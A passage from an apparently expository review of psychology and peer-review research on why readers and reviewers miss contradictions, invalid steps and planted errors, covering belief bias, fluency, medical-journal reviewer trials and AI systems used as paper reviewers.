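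Glenberg and colleagues made the task much easier in their main experiment. They told 94 psychology students that the texts could contain contradictions, asked the students to look for them, and went through a practice text with two examples. Each student then read three short texts. In two of these, the last two sentences contradicted each other. To get credit, students had to write down the numbers of both sentences and explain the problem. They also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4. Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones.

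In one text, the second-to-last sentence said that opinion polls were finding frequent, unexplained changes in voters' preferences. One version of the last sentence then explained "this stability" in public opinion, as if the text had already established it. Another version said that confusion may discourage people from taking part in politics and so stabilise their opinions, which presented the stability as new information. The table counts a student as confident if they gave a rating of 3 or 4.

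| Length of text | How the last sentence presents the clashing claim | Found the contradiction | Missed it and were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already established | 42 of 47 (89%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | As new | 32 of 47 (68%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | As already established | 30 of 47 (64%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 18 of 47 (38%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

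In the hardest condition, 62% of students who were looking for a contradiction missed one between two neighbouring sentences. (The paper's discussion gives a figure of up to 51%, but that leaves out students who missed it and were not confident.) In versions without a contradiction, students wrongly reported one in the last two sentences 15% of the time for one paragraph and 19% for three, so they were not simply more reluctant to object to longer texts. Combining these rates with the detection rates gives a d′ of roughly 2.3 in the easiest condition and 0.6 in the hardest.

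Glenberg and colleagues explain both effects by how readers connect sentences. When readers reach a phrase like "this stability", they look back to find out which stability the author means, and so notice the conflict. They don't look back when the text presents a claim as new, so they add it to their understanding of the text without noticing the problem. Extra paragraphs give readers more material to connect a sentence to, and not all of it reveals the conflict.

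Part of this has simpler explanations. The short version of the text about opinion polls has three sentences and the long version has ten, so a reader comparing every pair of sentences has three pairs to check in the short version and 45 in the long one. The versions with new information also changed the emphasis and gave a reason for the contradictory claim at the same time. The last sentence made sense by itself, like a bad step with a plausible justification, so the experiment can't show whether the emphasis or the justification hid the error.

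The emphasis effect doesn't seem to be general. Baker and Wagner (1987) read aloud sentences containing false information, and people caught 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses, according to Büttner's table. Kamas and colleagues take this to mean that people check information less thoroughly when a sentence presents it as given. The table above shows the reverse pattern. Perhaps the results differ because Baker and Wagner's errors contradicted general knowledge, and no phrase like "this stability" would have sent their listeners back to an earlier statement.

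Confidence was not much help in identifying who had missed something. Across all four conditions, students missed the contradiction in 32% of the cases that they rated 3 or 4, and in 46% of those that they rated lower. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume by default that they understand, and keep assuming it until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This saves effort and is usually reasonable. But a reader who makes no comparison gets no signal that anything is wrong, so a missed contradiction can feel the same as a sound text. (A later section describes similar overconfidence in people who read the reasoning of AI models.)

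Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, found that readers who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with a model in which reading a sentence first brings many ideas to mind, and ideas that fit together then strengthen one another while the others fade. Important statements get more weight, and if a reader gives them too much, a statement that conflicts with the main point can fade before the reader notices the conflict. Ordinary comprehension depends on the same process, since readers have to drop irrelevant meanings and minor details. Otero and Kintsch say that readers may put too much trust either in their overall interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs.

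Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because people also miss contradictions when they still have the facts they need. In an experiment in *Text validation*, participants judged whether particular sentences were consistent with the text and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people answered as accurately about the inconsistent sentences as about the consistent ones. In the museum example, a reader might accept that Anna bought a ticket at six but correctly answer "no" when asked whether the museum was open then. Someone checking an argument may therefore do better by asking "does 4 × 6 have to divide this number?" than by asking whether the line seems right.

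Readers can also react to an inconsistency they don't report. Anderson and Baker (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, found that readers slowed down at inconsistent sentences and looked back more often. First-year mathematics students also looked back somewhat more at lines that needed a warrant, but their verdicts were poor. *Text validation* proposes that readers check some of what they read automatically, without always becoming aware of a problem. If so, a reader who pauses or looks back at a line has a reason to examine it, but hasn't necessarily found an error.

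### Does easy reading hide errors?

A text can be easy to read because the type is clear, the sentences are well written, or the content fits together into a familiar story. Most of the dispute about fluency concerns type, which is the easiest of the three to manipulate in an experiment.

The idea that clear type might make readers careless comes from a broader theory. Schwarz and co-authors (2020) argue that people treat the ease or difficulty of thinking as information, for instance when they judge whether a statement is true or a source trustworthy. Difficulty might then work as a warning. To test this, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Students who saw the problems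 in a hard-to-read font got 2.45 right on average, compared with 1.90 for those who saw them in a normal font.

Song and Schwarz reported a similar effect on the Moses illusion in 2008. In two experiments, more people caught the distortion when the font was hard to read, but fewer answered an undistorted question correctly. A hard font might therefore make people more suspicious in general, while making them little or no better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones.

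The maths result did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replications, covering 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more. About 70% of the participants came from a single online experiment, but there was also no effect when every experiment was given equal weight. The hard-to-read font also didn't help people who did well on an intelligence test, although the original researchers had proposed it might.

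The original result was probably due to chance. The whole difference came from one of the three problems, about machines making widgets. With the hard-to-read font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 with the normal font. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half of the students with the normal font had also solved it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

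Replications on other tasks have mostly failed too. Two members of Meyer's team could not reproduce the font effect on the Moses question. For logic problems where an argument's validity conflicts with the believability of its conclusion, Meyer and colleagues count one successful replication and four failures. Collins reports in *The study that just won't die* that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, later repeated Alter's experiment on logic problems and found no effect. People did take slightly longer on the maths problems when the font was hard to read, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but they may have spent the extra time making out the words.

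These results make it unlikely that hard-to-read type helps prevent bad reasoning. They are less informative about fluent arguments, because participants in the maths experiments had to produce an answer, not find a mistake in someone else's working. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) distinguishes how easily people can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind, and the second may matter more here. The answer "10 cents" comes to mind quickly in any font, and a plausible step in an argument might too.

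The closest evidence on whether good prose hides errors comes from experiments on emphasis. In a French study in Büttner's table, people overlooked 9% of errors when the sentence stressed the incorrect word, as in "It was Moses who took two animals", and 34% when it stressed another word. Kamas and colleagues object that the study had no undistorted sentences for comparison, so the change in emphasis may only have made people readier to say "false". Emphasis also differs from ease of reading, since a sentence can stress any of its words and still read smoothly. To test the effect of good prose, researchers would have to write the same argument in smooth and clumsy versions, with and without the same error, and compare how well readers tell the versions with the error from those without it.

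Better evidence shows that people can miss an error in a familiar story. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. In Büttner's table, between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% for a bicycle crash. Burial fits what people expect after a plane crash, so they have less reason to stop at the word "survivors". When the question was about burying the "surviving dead", only 23% noticed, even though the two adjacent words contradict each other.

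Some of these people may have assumed the question was about the victims and answered it sensibly. It appeared in a short questionnaire about social issues, where respondents have little reason to look for mistakes. People who know that an argument may be flawed should do better, but many of the students who read Glenberg's texts missed the error even though they knew there might be one and what kind to look for.

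## Judging an argument by its conclusion

People who expect burials after a plane crash tend to overlook the word "survivors". Readers can similarly accept the steps of an argument because they expected its conclusion. The conclusion is a poor test of the steps, since a false rule can lead to a true conclusion, as it did in the argument about multiples of 24.

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are in fact true or whether the reader already believes the conclusion. The examples below are syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises about how categories overlap.

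| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

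The argument on the left has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises allow expensive cigarettes to be the only addictive things in the world. The argument on the right is valid, so if its conclusion is false, a premise must be false too, presumably the claim that nothing addictive is cheap. Readers who disbelieve a conclusion therefore have good reason to suspect an error, but it may be in a premise rather than in the step they are checking.

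### The 1983 experiments

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic arguments of all four kinds. Most students read the premises in short passages about subjects such as police dogs or smoking. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they said it did.

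| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. In all three experiments, validity raised acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable (by 38 to 49 percentage points) than when it was believable (by 0 to 24 points). Psychologists took this to mean that belief changes how well people reason, and they have argued about why ever since.

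*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) describes two main explanations of belief bias. Under "selective scrutiny", people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. Under "misinterpreted necessity", people do not fully grasp that a conclusion has to follow from the premises, not merely be compatible with them. When a conclusion is compatible with the premises but does not follow, they rely on their beliefs.

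Evans and colleagues suggested both ideas but doubted that selective scrutiny was the main cause. They had asked some students to think aloud. If selective scrutiny were responsible, students who began with the conclusion should have gone on to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They went on to the premises in 31% of cases when it was unbelievable and 27% when it was believable. Even students who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so reading in the right order only partly protected them.

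### Worse checking or a lower bar?

All this assumes that a gap in percentage points fairly measures reasoning ability, which Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit disputed in 2010. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the figures from one of the team's experiments. People accepted 86% of valid syllogisms and 61% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. People seem to reason better about conclusions they doubt if we compare the gaps, which are 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, but d′ is nearly the same, at about 0.8 and 0.9. Percentage gaps shrink when people accept nearly everything, because the rate for valid arguments can't go above 100%.

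On this view, belief bias is a response bias: a believable conclusion lowers people's criterion for accepting an argument and leaves their sensitivity unchanged.

Expectations can have a similar effect when the content is too abstract to believe or disbelieve. The same team gave two groups the same abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, but told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. Rotello and Heit calculated that accuracy was 74% on problems where the right answer matched what the group expected and 44% where it did not.

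Klauer and Kellen disputed the reanalysis in 2011, arguing that another model fitted the data better and that belief bias was more than a response bias. The 1983 figures also still differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions after conversion to d′, at roughly 0.7 and 1.4 in the second experiment and 0.9 and 1.6 in the third. But those experiments were small, and each student judged only four or eight arguments.

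Much better evidence comes from *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen, Dube and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 22 studies in which 993 people rated how sure they were that each syllogism was valid or invalid. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, on a version of d′ that does not assume equal spreads, though the spreads turned out to be close to equal. The uncertainty on each figure was about 0.16 either way, so the two are practically indistinguishable.

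Researchers can also remove response bias from the task. In two experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms together and had to say which was valid. A general readiness to accept arguments doesn't help people choose between two of them, and the researchers found no evidence of belief bias. In *Belief bias is response bias* (2019), Stephens, Dunn and Hayes also found a change in people's criterion for accepting arguments but not in their sensitivity to validity, even when different groups judged the believable and unbelievable conclusions.

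"Response bias" may still be too specific a name, because Trippas and colleagues point out that people would give the same verdicts if, instead of lowering their criterion, they felt every argument with a believable conclusion to be stronger by the same amount, valid or not. The average may also hide differences between people and tasks. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. According to Rotello and Heit, believability affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability who had unlimited time. Expert reviewers often have both the ability and the time, so the overall average may not apply to them.

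The best way to find a bad step depends on which view is right. If people check less carefully when they like the conclusion, then hiding it, or finding a reader who doubts it, should reveal more bad steps without producing more false alarms. If they only lower their bar for accepting the argument, a doubting reader will catch more errors but also reject more sound arguments. Rotello and Heit report that people caught 39% of invalid syllogisms when the conclusion was believable and 68% when it was not. They also wrongly rejected 14% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 32% of those with unbelievable ones.

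The misinterpreted necessity account makes a narrower prediction. Belief should matter most for a step that is compatible with the earlier lines but doesn't follow from them, like line 4 of "The Gap", and much less for a step that contradicts an earlier line.

These predictions have little direct support. A syllogism has only one inference, so the participants did not have to find a bad step among good ones. Asking readers to identify the bad step would help separate the views, since those who have only become more suspicious should often pick the wrong one.

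### Opinion and everyday arguments

Persuasive writing is rarely logically valid, because even excellent evidence does not guarantee a political conclusion. Researchers therefore compare stronger arguments with weaker ones, which often contain fallacies, or common patterns of bad reasoning. For example, a circular argument restates its claim as if it were evidence, and an appeal to authority relies on somebody important agreeing.

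On average, people with no special training can tell such arguments apart. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. The participants then rated the quality of one 75-word argument about each topic on a six-point scale. Good arguments offered relevant evidence. Authority-based arguments relied mainly on an endorsement, such as the president's. Inconsistent arguments included evidence for the opposite side in the middle, then reached their original conclusion without acknowledging it.

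Participants rated the good arguments 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above the appeals to authority. The researchers were surprised that the inconsistent arguments were rated higher than the appeals to authority, and suggest that readers may overlook a conflict when the individual statements are strong. That would fit the experiments on contradictory texts. But the statements in these arguments could all be true together, and a reader might reasonably take the middle one as a concession to the other side.

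The participants' own opinions affected their ratings more than the type of argument did. Someone who completely agreed with the conclusion rated the argument about 1.95 points higher than someone who completely disagreed. This effect was about the same for all three types of argument, so there was no sign that people distinguished good arguments from bad ones better when they disagreed with the conclusion.

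Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann later published three experiments of this kind in *Cognition*. According to Hedrih's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (2025), belief affected ratings about three times as much as argument quality did in the first experiment, and the second gave the same results. In the third, the inconsistent arguments for the left-wing and right-wing conclusions used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Left-leaning participants preferred the left-wing version, and right-leaning participants preferred the right-wing one. Because the two versions had the same content apart from the conclusion, this is good evidence that people were partly rating the conclusion.

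The "three times" figure depends on the materials because it compares the gap between strong supporters and strong opponents of a claim with the gap between two sets of arguments, and researchers could widen the second gap by writing worse arguments. The choice of analysis also matters, as it did for syllogisms. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) converted ratings into good-or-bad verdicts and applied signal detection theory. They found that people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when their beliefs were stronger.

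Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* that letting prior belief affect an argument's rating isn't necessarily irrational. Someone with strong independent evidence against a claim has good reason to think that an argument for it goes wrong somewhere. But it is a mistake to treat that suspicion as proof that a particular step is wrong, or to skip checking the steps because one likes the conclusion.

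Opinion also changes how much people find to criticise. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, made more attempts to refute them and judged them weaker. This looks like selective scrutiny, but people may raise extra objections to sound arguments as well as flawed ones. (The next section describes a related effect in reviewers, who find fewer faults in research papers that report positive results.)

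Ratings do not show whether people recognised a fallacy. Someone who gives a low rating to an argument that quotes the president may see that an endorsement is weak evidence, or may just dislike the president. To measure recognition, researchers have to ask people what is wrong with each argument. The same is true for the AI debates with inserted fallacies, discussed in a later section.

A test of whether training helps would need sound arguments too, because a course on fallacies could simply teach students to object more often. Instructions alone don't seem to be enough. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students twice to say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, but the students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Austin Dacey, who writes about teaching critical thinking, concentrates on mental laziness and myside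 bias (the tendency to favour one's own side), both of which a student could have despite knowing every fallacy by name.

### Judging your own argument as someone else's

People might judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this by getting people to judge their own arguments without realising it. They recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reason.

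The participants then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could change their answers. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented the participant's real answer and argument as the other person's, and the "reminder" showed an answer the participant had never given. This false reminder showed the correct answer to people who had been wrong and the most common wrong answer to people who had been right.

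When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% noticed the switch, and the others rejected 58% of their own arguments, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. Both experiments give a d′ of about 0.65.

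People were much less discerning while writing the arguments. In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick answer to each problem and could then change it when they wrote their reason. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, so justifying an answer barely helped them notice that it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people can evaluate arguments well but do so mostly for other people's arguments, especially those whose conclusions they reject. They link this to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that reasoning works best in discussion, where a speaker can start with a weak argument because listeners will point out its faults.

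That reading has some support, but the experiments do not rule out others. The main result excludes the participants who noticed the switch, about half of the total, and these exclusions were not random. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the manipulated problem correctly noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of those who remained were not paying much attention to the problems or their own answers.

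Participants who rejected an argument also kept the answer they believed they had already given. People seldom abandon an answer (on the same problem, 86% of participants in the second experiment kept their quick one), so some may have rejected the argument to keep their supposed earlier answer, not because they found a flaw. That tendency alone can't explain why people rejected more arguments for wrong answers. But participants judging those arguments saw the correct answer in the false reminder, and some may have recognised it as correct without finding anything wrong with their own argument.

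Trouche and colleagues also cite the 1983 experiments as evidence that people are more discerning about arguments whose conclusions they disagree with, but the pooled syllogism data do not support that as a general rule. The team's own results are more direct evidence, but participants never had to say what was wrong with the arguments they rejected.

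## Searching a research paper for unknown faults

In the experiments on belief, participants mostly read one short argument and answered one question about it. A scientist reviewing a paper for a journal has to search many pages of text, tables and figures without knowing how many faults they contain, of what kind, or where. This search can fail in ways that judging a single suspect step cannot. The reviewer may never examine the faulty passage, may check it for the wrong kind of fault, or may stop after finding enough reason to reject the paper. Reviewers also choose what to mention in their reports, so an error they noticed but thought too small to include looks the same as one they missed.

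### Trials at medical journals

In the 1990s, medical editors began to test reviewers by planting errors in papers. Baxt and colleagues (1998) used a report of a fictitious drug trial, and the reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. At the BMJ, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports that 221 responded. The median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, had no reliable effect on how many errors they found.

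*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger BMJ trial with 607 reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

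Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how the trial assigned people to treatments. Perhaps this is because anyone who learns to assess trials learns to check the randomisation, and a paper usually describes it in one place. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

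The trial mainly tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop and another received a self-teaching package based on the same materials. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. On the third paper, about six months later, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' first scores and for multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers' average rose more than the trained reviewers' averages did. Since the third paper was different, this may reflect differences between the papers more than how long the effect of training lasts.

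Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 74% of the untrained reviewers. Rejection was the right recommendation for all three papers. Because the trial included no sound papers, it can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling flawed papers from sound ones or just made them harsher.

### Stopping at a fatal flaw

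Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the reviewers in Godlee's experiment, later objected to the way it counted errors. In *Peer review not yet sunk*, a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, she wrote that she had told the BMJ the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. She was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same. Smith, a former BMJ editor, replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. Neither gave figures. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers in their own trial may also have stopped listing errors once they had found serious flaws.

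An editor deciding whether to publish a paper needs only one sufficient reason to reject it, so a reviewer can do the job without finding every error. Among reviewers in the BMJ trial who completed at least two reviews, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, although they found on average only 2.67 of its nine major errors. Judged by their recommendations, they did much better than the error counts suggest, though some of them may reject most of what they read.

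Stopping early is less convincing as an explanation of the low counts. If every reviewer stopped after listing three errors, as Greenhalgh did, and had the same chance of noticing each of the nine, an average of 2.58 would imply a chance of about 37% per error, instead of 29%. If half of the reviewers stopped after one error, the other half must have found 4.16 on average, which is still only 46% of the nine.

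Reviewers who didn't reject the paper found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had not found a flaw that would excuse them from reading on. In each of the three papers, fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who rejected the paper. If stopping early were the main problem, the reviewers who didn't reject should have found more errors. The comparison is partly circular, since finding serious errors leads reviewers to reject, but it does mean that many reviewers missed serious errors for some reason other than stopping early.

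An experiment at two orthopaedic journals in 2008 and 2009 largely avoids the problem, because its paper seemed good enough to publish. Researchers wrote a report of an imaginary, well-designed randomised trial and planted errors in it. They made two versions, which differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference between the treatments. Of the reviewers who received the positive version, 97% recommended publication, so hardly any can have stopped looking for errors because they had found a fatal flaw. They still found only 0.41 errors each on average. Reviewers of the no-difference version found 0.85 on average, and 80% of them recommended publication.

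The second comparison is a peer-review counterpart to belief bias. The two versions had identical methods sections, yet reviewers scored the methods 8.24 when the result was positive and 7.53 when it was not. As with the unbelievable syllogisms, reviewers of the disappointing result may have checked more carefully or just been readier to object. Counting the planted errors they caught can't distinguish these explanations, because it leaves out unfounded objections.

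The BMJ figure of 29% is probably somewhat too low for a paper with a single planted error, because reviewers would have no earlier flaw at which to stop. On the two assumptions above, the correction would be about 8 or 17 percentage points. Another effect works in the opposite direction, because a reviewer who has found a botched randomisation has good reason to distrust the rest of the paper, a warning that a single error doesn't provide.

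### Thirty-nine contradictions in one article

Readers have less reason to stop early when they don't have to recommend anything. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people in seven countries to examine the tables and figures of a published article for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot all be true. The article reported the STAR-heart study, which tested a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. None of the discrepancies had been planted. Cole and colleagues already knew of 37, and the participants found two more.

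Finding many of the errors required only arithmetic. The article reported that 18.1% of the 200 patients in the control group had a condition, but each patient is 0.5% of the group, so that percentage is impossible. In another table, a measure of oxygen use went from 1546 to 1539, but the article gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The article also apparently recorded check-ups for some patients after they had died or dropped out of contact.

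Participants found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% of them found none. The scoring was generous, because a participant who pointed out several examples of one type in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type there. Eighty-two percent of participants missed the easiest discrepancy, a significant difference between the two groups' heart function at the start. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart-failure severity that has no negative values.

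These readers were less expert than the BMJ's reviewers. Half were medical students, and the median time spent, among those who reported it, was 20 minutes. Experience and time helped only a little. Participants who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the errors. The errors were also harder to find in one respect. The article had already passed peer review and a later statistical re-review, so the remaining contradictions were ones that earlier readers had missed or let stand.

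Many participants apparently read the tables to learn what happened, even though they had been told to check whether the numbers agreed. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards what they had been looking for, many said they had been comparing the groups or looking for possible conclusions. Only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the first two tables.

### What extra reviewers add

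If one reviewer finds 29% of the major errors, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Suppose that each of nine errors has a probability p of being found by any one reviewer, and that reviewers work independently. All n reviewers miss a given error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share that at least one of them finds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.287, which matches the average for the first BMJ paper, three reviewers together find 1 − 0.713³, or 64%.

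This assumes all the errors are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that a reviewer has a 0.6 chance of finding each of three errors and a 0.13 chance of finding each of the other six. A single reviewer still finds 2.58 errors on average (3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.13), but three reviewers together now find only 54% of the errors, because the second and third mostly rediscover the easy ones.

| Reviewers | Share found if all errors are equally hard | Share found if three are easy and six hard | Share of the six hard errors found |
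|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 34% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 75% |

To find 90% of the errors on average, an editor would need seven reviewers in the first case and 14 in the second.

The evidence fits the second case better. If every discrepancy in the STAR-heart study had been equally easy to find, the chance of 260 independent readers all missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. Yet they all missed the impossible severity score. For an error like that, the number of readers matters much less than whether any of them thinks to do the necessary calculation.

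Reviewers are not fully independent either. Those trained in the same field may check the same things and take the same things for granted, in which case even the 54% is too high. An editor might catch more errors by dividing the work, for instance by asking one reviewer to check the statistics and another the paper's account of earlier research. This should help most with the hard errors, if they are hard because few people look for them.

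Extra reviewers also bring extra false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of making an unfounded serious objection to a sound paper, three independent reviewers have a 27% chance of producing at least one. The editor then has to judge whether the objection is right, which is easier than an open search because it concerns a particular passage. (Panels of judges in AI debates, which a later section covers, have a different task, since they vote on an answer and don't pool lists of faults.)

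Giving reviewers a list of things to look for involves a similar trade-off. In a 2019 study, early-career researchers used a tool that took them through the items a trial report should contain. They were more likely than journals' usual reviewers to detect inadequate reporting, but they raised false alarms about 39% of the adequately reported items, compared with 23% for the usual process. When a trial had kept its original main outcome, they wrongly reported a switch 23% of the time, compared with 2% for the usual process.

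### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system might suit open search because it doesn't get bored or have other work to do. An early test suggested that the instructions matter a great deal. In 2023, Liu and Shah wrote 13 short papers with one deliberate error each and gave them to GPT-4. According to *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, it found seven of the errors. It did poorly when asked simply to review a paper and better when asked to look for errors.

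Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *FLAWS*. They took papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and had AI models alter the text to invalidate one key claim in each. After a filter removed trivial changes, 713 paper-error pairs remained. Five leading models of the time then ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain an error. The best, GPT-5, included the right passage in its top three in 19% of cases and in its top ten in 39%. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 16% and 20%.

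Each paper had only one planted error and the models had ten guesses, so stopping early can't explain these misses. Someone who checked ten passages from GPT-5 for every paper would have found the planted error in about one passage out of 26, though some of the others may have contained real faults that nobody had catalogued. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71% of the planted errors, but the papers and errors were different from those in *FLAWS*, and the system could make any number of comments. Developers have since replaced all five models in *FLAWS* with much stronger ones, so its 2025 scores probably underestimate what AI reviewers can do now.

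Dividing up the search seems to help AI systems. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics, and it criticised its own draft. On published papers with planted weaknesses, it did substantially better than a model that simply wrote a review. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stages from that of the tools or the self-criticism.

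The conference also surveyed its authors and reviewers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues. Among reviewers and the senior committee members above them, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. These are impressions from people who chose to respond and who knew which review came from an AI, so they are weaker evidence than a count of known errors. But they suggest that people and AI systems find different errors easy to catch, which makes an additional reviewer useful.

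*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the overlap more directly by comparing reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with 45 scientists assessing the individual criticisms. About a quarter of the points raised by AI reviewers had no counterpart in the human reviews. Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Low overlap isn't always good, because two reviewers who make different mistaken objections also overlap little. Still, the formula for independent reviewers will overstate the benefit of running several similar AI systems on the same paper, and an editor who already has one AI review will probably learn more from a person than from a second AI.

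## Checking work that is usually right: clinicians and rare errors

A doctor who reads a colleague's note, or a software-drafted reply to a patient, expects the text to be right, and it usually is, whereas a scientist who reviews a paper expects to find faults. The earlier example of two readers assumed that their hit and false-alarm rates would stay the same when the share of flawed arguments fell from 50% to 2%, but experiments on visual search show that such rates can change a great deal.

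### Rare targets in pictures

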